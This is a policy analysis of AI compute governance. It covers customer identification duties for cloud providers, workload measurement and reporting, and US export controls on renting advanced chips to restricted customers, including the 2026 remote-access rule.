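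The proposal appears to have stalled. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists it as not enacted in the entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025. In March 2026, President Trump extended the national emergency on which both orders relied. His notice in the Federal Register (2026) mentions the revocation of Executive Order 14110 but still lists Executive Order 13984 among the measures taken under the emergency. The Commerce Department therefore seems to keep its authority to require checks on foreign customers, but the order behind the provisions on foreign resellers and training runs has been revoked.

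### California's computing-cluster duty

California's legislature passed a narrower duty in 2024 as part of SB 1047, a bill mainly about the developers of very large AI models. It applied to anyone operating a "computing cluster", which the bill defined as connected machines that could train AI and had a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. The duty began when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which in most cases meant one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. A cluster of the minimum size could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 34 days at 34% utilisation.

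The operator had to obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means and source of payment, and business purpose, and assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. It had to repeat these checks each time the customer sought that much computing power again. It also had to log the internet addresses used for access, keep records for seven years and be able to shut down the customer's workloads promptly. The duty covered both American and foreign customers.

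But the bill did not mention beneficial owners. An operator could have recorded a shell company's name, bank and telephone number and arguably complied. The fines were small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, with a cap of $10 million for related violations. They might have persuaded an operator to do routine paperwork, which costs little, but not to turn down a dubious customer with a contract worth over $100 million, even if the state had been certain to find out. The attorney general could also have sought an injunction or damages, which would have been a more serious threat.

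Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether a system was used in a risky setting. He said little about the bill's requirement that operators of computing clusters identify their customers. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents but does not require cluster operators to identify customers.

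| | Egan and Heim | Federal proposal | SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose identity the provider checks | Any customer above roughly GPT-4's training compute | Foreign customers of any size | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model |
| Beneficial owners | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Purpose | Yes | Not in the minimum | Yes |
| Record retention | No set period | Two years after last use or closure | Seven years |
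| Outcome | Not adopted | Apparently stalled | Vetoed |

### Whether firms ask when they are supposed to

The best evidence on such checks comes from a field experiment on firms that sell shell companies. *Global Shell Games* (2014), by Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman, describes how the researchers posed as 21 fictitious consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries, asking for help setting up a company. International standards call on such firms to identify their clients. The researchers recorded whether each firm replied and what identification it asked for, but did not complete any purchase.

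They also randomly assigned each firm a version of the email, so differences in the replies show the effect of the wording. Some senders came from low-risk countries, while others had profiles suggesting corruption or terrorist financing. Some emails mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and some offered extra money for confidentiality.

Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% did not ask for any identity document. Many ignored even obvious signs of crime. Mentioning the rules or the penalties did not make firms more likely to comply. Offering extra money made them much less likely to ask for certified documents.

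Firms in tax havens complied more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The most likely explanation is that foreign governments had pressed the havens for years to license and supervise these firms, while American states required very little of theirs. Supervision therefore seems to matter more than a country's wealth or reputation. This is consistent with the Bank of Boston case, where a legal duty had little effect until somebody enforced it.

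Averages also understate how easily a determined customer can avoid identification. If each replying firm independently had a 22% chance of asking for nothing, a customer who received ten replies would have a 92% chance of finding at least one such firm (1 − 0.78¹⁰). The researchers similarly calculated how many firms in each country a customer would need to approach before one offered an untraceable company.

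Compute providers have more reason than these firms to learn about their customers. Setting up a company is often a cheap, one-off sale, whereas a large chip rental lasts for months and exposes the provider to unpaid bills. The provider can also end the service later. The experiment is a better guide to marketplaces, resellers and small neoclouds that accept customers online than to a hyperscaler negotiating a nine-figure contract. It also measured whether firms asked for documents, which is easier than judging whether the documents are genuine.

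However, one result from Findley, Nielson and Sharman applies directly, because the certificate of incorporation that the neocloud receives comes from the industry they tested. The firm that formed the customer may never have known who owned it, so a genuine certificate can belong to an anonymous company. Egan and Heim hoped that a US Treasury rule requiring companies to disclose their owners would help from January 2024. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers rely heavily on what American customers choose to tell them.

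### The case for a mandate

Providers benefit from only part of the check. They want to know that a customer will pay and not defraud them, so they can mostly decide for themselves how to verify a payment card. Finding the owner behind a solvent company takes time and may lose them a sale, while most of the benefit goes to other people. Under a voluntary standard, customers could also switch to a provider that doesn't follow it, and the shell-company experiment suggests that a few lax firms are enough to defeat the standard.

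Lawsuits can't easily fill the gap, because they depend on the same records. Investigators may trace an attack to a provider's machines, but they need the provider's customer file to identify who was using them. If the file contains only a false name, the customer escapes and the provider is the only one left to sue. A rule can specify in advance what the file must contain.

The location of some customers is another reason to use domestic law. Export rules already give some providers a reason to ask where a customer is headquartered. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* describes May 2025 guidance on chips used to train models for Chinese companies. But those rules give providers no reason to identify the owner of a reckless start-up in Ohio.

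Outside inspectors can check compliance fairly well by reading a sample of files and by placing test orders through invented companies, as *Global Shell Games* did. Annual figures on failed verifications, as in the federal proposal, would help them choose whom to visit, since a marketplace with thousands of foreign customers and no failures is probably not checking them carefully. It would be harder for inspectors to tell whether the named owner is the real one, so the law should also penalise customers who lie.

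Identifying large AI customers therefore needs a mandate, which should cover fewer services than the federal proposal but include domestic customers. It should require providers to identify beneficial owners and ask what the compute is for, each of which either SB 1047 or the federal minimum left out. The threshold also has to be far below the scale of frontier training. One natural ceiling is roughly 750 H100s, the level at which the new remote-access rule takes a customer's Chinese parent company into account, but a threshold of a few hundred chips would also catch a customer that splits an order for 1,000 between two neoclouds.

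The cost at that level would be modest. At an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour, the 1,000-chip order is worth $4.3 million. A hundred hours of investigation, at the $118 an hour that BIS assumed for a manager, would cost $11,800, or about 0.3% of the contract. For a ten-chip order over the same period, that investigation would cost more than a quarter of the revenue, so smaller customers should face only a basic identity and payment check unless something about them looks suspicious.

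## Measuring and reporting large workloads

A provider that has identified its customer still doesn't know what the customer does with the chips. Most AI laws that refer to computing power concern the training of very large models, and they define "very large" by the number of operations the training takes. A provider can estimate that number from the customer's bills, but it has more trouble working out whether the operations were used for training.

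### Estimating the total

Suppose a customer rents 758 H100s for 90 days, which is roughly the number of chips at which the new remote-access rule begins to apply. An H100 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds. Multiplying chips, peak rate, utilisation and time, as before, gives a total at 40% utilisation of

$$758 \times (9.89 \times 10^{14}) \times 0.40 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \approx 2.3 \times 10^{24}$$

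The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer would need 386 days to reach that threshold and more than ten years to reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in Executive Order 14110.

The provider knows the number of chips, their peak rate and the hours from its own records, so utilisation is the main uncertainty. Heim and colleagues describe two ways to estimate it. A *theoretical* estimate assumes a typical figure, and an *empirical* one uses measurements such as the chips' activity counters. For many customers the provider can assume 100% utilisation, which gives a ceiling. In this example the ceiling is 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the EU line. But an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, which would raise the ceiling to 1.2 × 10²⁵, above the line, and the provider may not know which precision the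 customer used.

The developer may honestly arrive at a different total from the provider's. Chips often repeat calculations during training because storing the earlier results would take too much memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a developer that reports a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) distinguishes *model FLOP*, which leave out the repeats, from *hardware FLOP*, which include them. A law that compares the two companies' figures has to specify which measure both must report, or regulators will suspect honest developers of under-reporting.

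### Telling training from other work

A customer's total compute use is only an upper limit on the size of any single job. The same 10²⁵ FLOP could train one large model or fifty small ones, or cover months of inference (running a finished model to answer users). Sorting jobs into these categories is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues assess how each kind of record helps with this classification and how easily a customer could disguise the evidence.

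| What the provider can observe | What it suggests | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips | The largest job the customer could run | Hardly at all |
| Hours of use | The most computation the customer could have done | Hardly at all |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and in what pattern | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between machines | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes, but it could be costly |

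The patterns differ because training requires an extra step. In both training and inference, the chips process text forwards through the model. In training, they then work backwards through the model to calculate how to adjust it. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) notes that the backward step takes about twice as much computation as the forward one. Training therefore uses about three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

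Large training runs also make a site's power use rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips calculate together, exchange their results and start again. Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the mix of work keeps changing.

By 2024, researchers had trained classifiers to distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues, writing that year, were cautious about this result because the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of machine, and because even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

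Rahman and Tajdari got better results from 1,404 jobs they ran on nine GPU models. They recorded measurements such as power, temperature and memory use once a second, without looking at code or data. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and misclassified 3.06% of the other work as training.

These error rates can still produce more false flags than correct ones. Suppose a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, 20 of which are undeclared training. At these rates, the classifier would probably flag all 20, but also about 30 of the other 980, so three in five flagged customers would have done nothing wrong. A flag is therefore a good reason to question the customer, but not to cut it off.

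Some customers will also try to disguise their training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise, each against a classifier that had not seen that family. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest families, whose designers knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. But when Rahman and Tajdari spread disguised training over several chips, the classifier caught at least 99.6% of it. This is encouraging because frontier training always uses many chips, although the largest machine they tested had only eight.

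The readings are also useless if the customer can falsify them. This is a small problem when the provider runs the software that manages the machines. But customers who rent "bare metal" machines control all the software, and a colocation landlord usually has no login. In those cases, the provider could measure electricity use from outside the machines.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter on a data centre's power supply. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The most effective disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but a full day of monitoring still caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing power to get the same result. Few developers would want to use it if it doubled the cost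 of a $100 million training run.

However, no one has confirmed these figures in a real data centre, and other workloads with a regular cycle can trigger the same alarm. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise warns that power data alone cannot distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used real measurements, but from a single chip running a very small model. The method records the current the chip draws during the customer's declared work, then flags anything that looks different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second recordings that contained training, disguised or not, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 1,000 chips would raise about 2,700 false alarms a day. The method also depends on a sound reference recording.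 If the customer secretly trains a model while the provider makes that recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign of a problem.

### Who has to report

The EU's 10²⁵ presumption applies to the company that develops the model, which the Act confusingly calls the "provider". A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty under this rule to report what its customers train.

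Executive Order 14110 required developers to report their own training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP, and owners of very large clusters to report their clusters' locations and computing power. A rule requiring compute providers to report foreign customers' large training runs was proposed in 2024 but never finalized.

The order is no longer in force, but California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold to define a frontier model (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*). Like the EU presumption, this threshold applies to developers. If a developer understates its training compute, neither law provides the regulator with a routine second figure from the company that rented out the chips to check it against.

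Other countries have even fewer binding rules to check developers against. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, including the EU, and found that only 22% of the relevant provisions were in binding law. A provider's report is most useful where it can help enforce a developer's legal duty.

Pistillo and colleagues see a training compute threshold as a filter that picks out models for closer examination, not as a measure of danger. They also want a way to update it, because better algorithms could let developers build an advanced model with much less computation. Using the threshold as a filter also suits providers, which can measure computation much better than they can judge what a model can do.

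### What the figures miss

A provider can fairly easily add up the computation one customer uses across several of its sites, but the customer can still split its work between providers. Heim and colleagues argue that a well-placed threshold makes this difficult. Each new generation of models typically takes about ten times as much computation as the last. If the threshold is just above the current generation, a developer of the next one would need more than ten large providers to stay below the threshold at each, and there are not many large providers.

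The argument is convincing for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP against a 10²⁶ threshold. But a run of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP needs only two providers to keep each share below that threshold, and a lower threshold would bring many more providers within reach.

Providers can close part of this gap by reporting the computing speed available to a customer as well as the total computation it used. At 40% utilisation, about 32,500 H100s would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. If a customer rented that many from three providers, one after another for a month each, every provider would record only a third of the threshold. But each would also report supplying a cluster that could reach the threshold in 90 days, and three such reports about one company would be conspicuous. The reports would be much less conspicuous if the customer used a different front company each time, which is another reason to identify beneficial owners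 first.

According to *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), the EU and US training thresholds also place no obligations on inference, although developers can now get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or by sampling many answers. In one of the paper's illustrations, a capability that would normally take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might take only 10²⁴ if the model runs enough extra computation each time someone uses it. The customer with 758 H100s could do 10²⁴ FLOP of training in 39 days.

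A provider could count inference operations just as easily, but the total would be harder to interpret. Heim and colleagues note that the total indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. This matters if the model is dangerous, but the provider usually doesn't know which model is running. A popular homework assistant could use far more computing power than a small group attacking banks. Inference is also easier to distribute, because copies of a model don't need to be in the same building.

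Ansari rates twenty methods of governing inference, from monitoring to enforcement, and finds that fifteen already have a basis in commercial products but none is adequate against a state-level operator that runs the model itself and wants to deceive the regulator. These are one researcher's judgements, although a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five. Ansari also notes that monitoring individual queries intrudes more on users' privacy than measuring a training run does, so a provider should be slower to adopt it.

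Providers also cannot yet verify finer details, such as the training data or whether the developer ran a particular safety test. This was already a problem under Executive Order 14110, which set a much lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The customer with 758 H100s would cross that threshold in less than four days, but its provider could not tell whether the lower threshold applied.

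Confidential computing may eventually let customers prove such details, but Heim and colleagues caution that nobody has fully tested these methods in commercial use, so a legislature should not yet require them.

### Confidentiality and the problem of reporting alone

A provider can measure a workload without reading any code, but the measurements are still sensitive. If an AI company's use jumps from 5,000 chips to 40,000, a competitor who saw the figures could guess, months before the announcement, that the company has started training a new model. A government database covering every large developer would therefore be valuable to rivals, investors and spies.

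Heim and colleagues suggest several protections for customers. Regulators could see high-level totals on request, while the detailed logs stay with the provider unless an investigation requires them. Alternatively, a provider could report a customer only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This would protect more customers but leave the decision to a provider that may not want to offend its largest customer. Routine reports of a few totals seem preferable because the provider has no discretion over whom to name.

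Foreign customers may object more to who receives a report than to what it contains. Heim and colleagues point out that in 2022 US authorities used the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act to require Microsoft to give them access to at least 42,000 accounts. They propose that, among close allies, a provider could report to the customer's own government, which would then share some information with the United States. That would reassure a French company, but be of little use if the French government had no agency to read the reports.

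*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) contains the most concrete plan for the reports. Each provider would use a customer's records to calculate the total FLOP of that customer's jobs, then check the result against the chip-hours billed. Twice a year, it would send the totals to BIS or to accredited auditors. Avellar and Grunewald would limit this to large customers in high-risk countries, and they expect providers to need a system for sharing information so that customers can't avoid the limits by splitting their work.

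The plan was designed for export controls, but a domestic regulator could use the same calculation. Using auditors would keep commercial records out of government hands, although the United States would first have to create a system for accrediting the auditors. The reporting timetable is a weakness for safety purposes because a developer could start and finish a 90-day training run between two reports.

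A provider could also do all this voluntarily, by putting a reporting clause in its contracts and sending totals to a government institute or an industry body. But suppose two neoclouds offer 5,000 chips at the same price, and only one will tell the government how the customer uses them. A customer with something to hide would choose the other, and an honest customer worried about leaks might too. The neocloud that reports would lose business, and the regulator would receive figures mainly about customers who didn't mind having their use reported. Voluntary reporting would also lack whatever penalties a law might impose on officials who disclose the data.

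A provider can more easily publish aggregate figures that don't name customers, such as the share of its chips used for training. These could help a government follow trends in AI development, but they wouldn't help it find a developer that had failed to report.

### The case for a reporting duty

Providers already measure workloads for their own purposes, but they gain almost nothing from reporting them to a regulator. A law therefore has to require reporting, and it has to cover every large provider because customers could otherwise switch to one that doesn't report.

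Outsiders can check the totals well. Suppose a provider owns 20,000 H100s, or 87.6 million chip-hours over half a year, and reports that customers used 60 million and 10 million were idle. An inspector would ask about the other 17.6 million, which at 40% utilisation could amount to about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than enough to train a model above the EU threshold. Electricity bills and chip purchase records would make it harder for the provider to invent idle time or hide machines.

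Lawsuits can do little to make developers report training runs, because failing to report doesn't injure anyone directly, and a later victim would struggle to show that a report would have prevented the harm. Export controls could make similar reports a licence condition for data centres abroad, but Executive Order 14110 was mainly concerned with American developers, many of which train their models in the United States. The main reporting duty therefore belongs in domestic law.

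The reporting duty could start when a customer's total passes 10²⁵ FLOP over twelve months. About 800 H100s running all year at 40% utilisation would reach that total. Providers that followed the rule proposed for large orders would already have identified the owners of nearly every such customer. Many of these customers would be running chatbots or training several small models, so the report should give only the customer's name, its total and the size of its largest cluster. A provider should also notify the regulator promptly when it supplies a cluster that could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, rather than in the next routine report.

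The law shouldn't yet require providers to classify workloads. The best classification results come from one-chip experiments, eight-chip machines and simulations, and a fixed standard could soon become outdated as developers change how they train models. Providers can use classifiers to decide which customers to question, and the regulator can ask a developer directly what it did with 10²⁶ FLOP.

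## Export controls on renting chips in foreign data centres

A Chinese company that wants the computing power of 1,000 H100s can try to buy the chips or rent them in another country. American export law has restricted buying them since October 2022. For years it mostly did not restrict renting them, because export controls apply to items that cross borders and a rented chip stays in the data centre.

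### How a law about goods came to reach a service

In January 2009, BIS issued an advisory opinion that supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the Export Administration Regulations. The customer sends in data and gets back results, but never receives the machine. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS reaffirmed this position in 2014 and took a similar view of software. A foreigner could use a program on an American server without causing an export, as long as they couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

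The opinion became important once BIS restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. A company in Shenzhen could no longer buy H100s without a licence, but it could apparently rent them from a data centre in Malaysia.

#### Chips "for an entity" in China

In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the previous year's chip controls. Among other changes, it required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world "for an entity" if that entity or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), the purpose was to stop such companies from obtaining chips through their foreign subsidiaries and branches. If the Shenzhen company set up a subsidiary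 in Singapore to buy H100s, the seller would now need a licence.

The rule did not expressly cover someone else's Singapore data centre that rented its chips to the Shenzhen company. BIS knew about the issue, because it asked for public comments on the risks of IaaS providers at the same time (Mondaq, 2023). The request suggests that BIS still considered the question at least partly open.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. National Law Review (2026) links this to new data centres that supplied computing power to China. It says some of the chips were probably also smuggled into China, although there seemed little reason to do this when renting appeared to be lawful.

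#### The AI Diffusion Rule and its abandonment

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in January 2025 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required licences for advanced chips worldwide, treated groups of countries differently, and set security conditions for some large data centres. It also controlled the export of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, for some of the most advanced models whose developers keep the weights private.

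The control on model weights gave BIS an indirect way to regulate chip rentals, because a customer can take the weights home after a training run even though the chips stay in the data centre. If the customer exported a controlled model without a licence, the provider of the chips might have aided and abetted the violation. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) therefore advised IaaS providers to ask whether customers intended to export their models, and to apply for a licence where necessary.

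Few providers are likely to have had time to set up such a procedure. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but that month the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

BIS issued guidance when it announced that it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS told exporters to watch for infrastructure-as-a-service (IaaS) providers that train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. BIS treated such a provider as a "red flag", a sign that the chips might support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. It also warned that it might add foreign companies to the Entity List if they trained models for those purposes.

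The guidance focused especially on data centres above 10 megawatts. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, a 10-megawatt site can run around 7,000 of them. But the guidance was about possible military uses, so it did not clearly prevent a Chinese shopping company from renting 5,000 chips to train a chatbot.

BIS later reminded exporters that the October 2023 control was older than the Diffusion Rule and still applied. The promise not to enforce the Diffusion Rule did not cover chips for entities headquartered in embargoed countries, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*. Exporters still had to decide whether chips rented to such an entity counted as "for" it.

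#### Customer checks inside China

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its policy on selling some chips directly to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips. BIS previously presumed it would deny licences for these chips. It now considers each application on its merits if the exporter meets certain conditions, including customer checks.

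The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough supply and that making chips for China won't take manufacturing capacity away from them. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips' performance, according to a summary in the Federal Register. The law firm Pillsbury says that shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States.

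The recipient must have procedures for checking customers and keeping unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely. Without this condition, a Chinese cloud company could obtain a licence for 10,000 H200s and rent them to a weapons laboratory that could not have obtained a licence itself. BIS will struggle to inspect these procedures, since the chips, the provider and probably most of its customers are in China. The condition is therefore more useful for rejecting buyers without credible procedures than for checking whether buyers follow their procedures after delivery.

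### What the November 2026 rule controls

The broadest control on rentals is the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. In its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for advanced AI.

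The rule does not reclassify renting a chip as an export. It controls the chip and asks what its recipient will do with it. The new section 744.24 of the regulations requires a licence when three things are true:

- Someone exports advanced chips, sends them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country.
- The chips are going to a data centre that gives restricted customers access to more than 12 million units of aggregate TPP, or will do so.
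- The sender has "knowledge" of this.

The 2009 opinion therefore applies much more narrowly. Renting out a chip still isn't an export, but an exporter needs a licence to export a chip if it knows the chip will support a large enough rental to a restricted customer.

The control applies whether the data centre is in Malaysia or Germany, and it also covers chips built into foreign-made servers. Export law often exempts a foreign product with only a small share of American content, but someone who knows about a prohibited use cannot use this exemption. Otherwise a server maker could put H100s into a foreign-made machine and argue that they were only a minor part of it.

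BIS will decide licence applications case by case. It can also tell a particular company that it needs a licence because specified items pose an unacceptable risk, according to a second article in the National Law Review.

The case-by-case policy is more lenient than the one for selling the most powerful chips to China, under which BIS still presumes that it will deny the licence. On paper, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of renting 1,000 of Nvidia's B300s in Malaysia than of importing them. This makes some sense, because ending a rental is easier than retrieving an exported chip. In practice, the difference depends on how BIS decides the applications.

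#### Counting to 12 million

Total processing performance multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. A multiply-accumulate, the basic step of AI arithmetic, counts as two operations:

$$\text{TPP} = 2 \times \text{peak multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions} \times \text{bit length}$$

An H100 can perform about 494.75 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates a second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832. At 8 bits, the chip is twice as fast but each number is half as long, so the TPP is the same. The provider can therefore calculate TPP without knowing which precision the customer uses, which it would need to know to estimate total FLOP.

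Dividing the threshold by the TPP of one H100 gives

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 757.96$$

so 757 H100s are just below the threshold and 758 are just above it. The National Law Review made the same calculation for other hardware.

| Hardware | Approximate TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
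| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

As chips improve, customers will be able to use fewer of them before reaching the threshold. A restricted customer can use 757 H100s without triggering this control, but only three full racks of B300s. The AI Diffusion Rule was looser in one respect, since it would have let a customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 H100s.

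The threshold is based on how much hardware a customer can access at one time, regardless of how long the customer uses it. Renting 758 H100s exceeds the threshold even if the rental lasts only a day. A customer could rent 757 for a year without exceeding it, and at 40% utilisation that year's work would come close to the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. A Chinese developer willing to wait could therefore train a fairly large model without triggering the control, although a frontier developer would consider this amount of hardware very modest.

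The neocloud's order for 1,000 H100s amounts to 15.8 million TPP, about a third above the threshold. Splitting the order between two of the neocloud's own sites might not avoid the threshold, because the rule adds up capacity across "linked data centres". These are sites whose networks let them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a single system. The connection can be digital, so the buildings can be far apart.

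Two unrelated neoclouds that each supply 500 chips would normally have no such connection. Each would provide only 7.9 million TPP, and neither would need a licence under section 744.24. A customer could in principle rent 757 H100s from each of ten separate companies, or 7,570 in total. Chips spread out this way would be better suited to running many copies of a finished model than to training a large one. If the customer linked the sites itself, BIS might decide that they were connected.

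Law firms also describe the count in different ways. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers to computing power provided to "a" restricted company, and advises data centres to keep a running total for each customer group. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) refers to restricted "companies". If a data centre rents 100 H100s to each of ten unrelated Chinese start-ups, no single customer comes close to the threshold, but the data centre is well over it if BIS adds them together. Providers that serve many small Chinese customers need BIS to clarify which method applies.

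#### What the seller has to find out

An exporter has "knowledge" if it is aware of a high probability that something is true, so it can't avoid the control by ignoring strong hints. In a note to section 744.24, BIS also expects a chip seller to obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, and to be able to produce it for BIS. Those checks should cover whether people or companies in restricted countries own or control any customer, directly or indirectly.

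Suppose the neocloud doesn't have 1,000 spare H100s and orders them from a server maker, which asks who will use them. The neocloud can supply the customer's certificate of incorporation and the name of its director, but it doesn't know who owns the customer. Under the rule, a data centre that won't or can't provide enough information raises a red flag. Unless the server maker can resolve the doubt, BIS will presume that the server maker knew about a prohibited use. The server maker therefore has to get better answers, apply for a licence or turn down the sale.

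This gives the neocloud a commercial reason to identify the beneficial owner, which no American domestic rule currently does. The pressure comes from a supplier whose chips it needs, and BIS can concentrate on a limited number of sellers instead of inspecting every data centre in the world. But the neocloud may have to show its supplier part of its customer list, which is among its most valuable secrets. The supplier also wants to make the sale, so it has less reason to check a plausible answer than to insist on getting one.

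Suppose the neocloud's new customer is based in Singapore and a Chinese investor owns 30% of it. The licence requirement depends on where the company and its ultimate parent are headquartered, and a 30% shareholder usually isn't a parent. But the seller is still supposed to learn about the investor, because the questions about ownership are broader than the licence requirement. Holland & Knight reads the note as taking a broad view of who counts as an ultimate parent, based on control as well as ownership. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) also describes the export control as covering companies that restricted persons own or control.

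BIS wants to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. A Chinese developer could otherwise move its headquarters to Singapore on paper while the same people kept running it. Before accepting the order, the neocloud should therefore find out what the 30% shareholder can do, such as appoint directors or veto decisions.

According to Holland & Knight, the rule can also require a licence when a data centre's customer is from an unrestricted country but trains advanced models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or supplies them to one. For example, if a French laboratory rents 1,000 H100s and provides the resulting model to a bank in Shanghai, the rule could cover the whole rental, provided that the exporter has reason to know this.

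This is the hardest part to check. BIS expects a seller to collect information about who owns a data centre's customers, but ownership records don't show whom a French laboratory supplies with models. The neocloud would have to ask the laboratory and, as with most questions about purpose, largely trust the reply.

#### Chips that are already in place

The control would be easy to avoid if it applied only on the day of delivery. A data centre operator could buy 1,000 chips for European customers and rent them to a Chinese company a month later.

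BIS treats a change of use as a new transfer within the foreign country, even though the chips don't move. The data centre then needs authorisation, even if it took no part in the original export. A company that ships chips without a licence must also tell the recipient that any later restricted use will need authorisation. Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) concludes that it is no longer enough for a company to show that its servers are in a friendly country.

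This provision comes closer than any other in the rule to regulating the service directly. Even if the neocloud bought its chips lawfully years ago and has no new supplier asking questions, signing up the wrong customer can create a licence requirement for hardware it already owns.

Data centres that were serving restricted customers before the rule appeared have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) points out that the transition covers data centres that provide a "significant volume" of computing power, which BIS did not define for this purpose, although more than 12 million TPP is a reasonable guess. Data centres that continue serving these customers without a licence could face restrictions on the exports they receive in future. Applying within the 90 days is not enough, so a provider that applies in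 January may have to suspend its customer's access if BIS takes six weeks to reply.

#### The exclusion for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to computing power used only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses the next video on a social network or suggests products in an online shop. BIS considers these systems less dangerous than general-purpose models. The exporter has to file a report with BIS listing the customer, the amount of computing power and the checks it carried out.

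The exclusion covers only systems "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to rank, filter or suggest commercial products, services or content. A system that generates text, images, audio, video or software doesn't qualify.

A large Chinese social media company could plausibly need thousands of chips for recommendations and also want to train a language model. Suppose it rents 2,000 H100s, runs its recommender on them during the day and trains the language model at night. The language model training would disqualify it from the exclusion, but someone would have to detect it. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier could help distinguish training from other work, but recommender systems also need training, so the provider would have to tell the two kinds of training apart. The exclusion therefore depends heavily on what the customer says it is doing.

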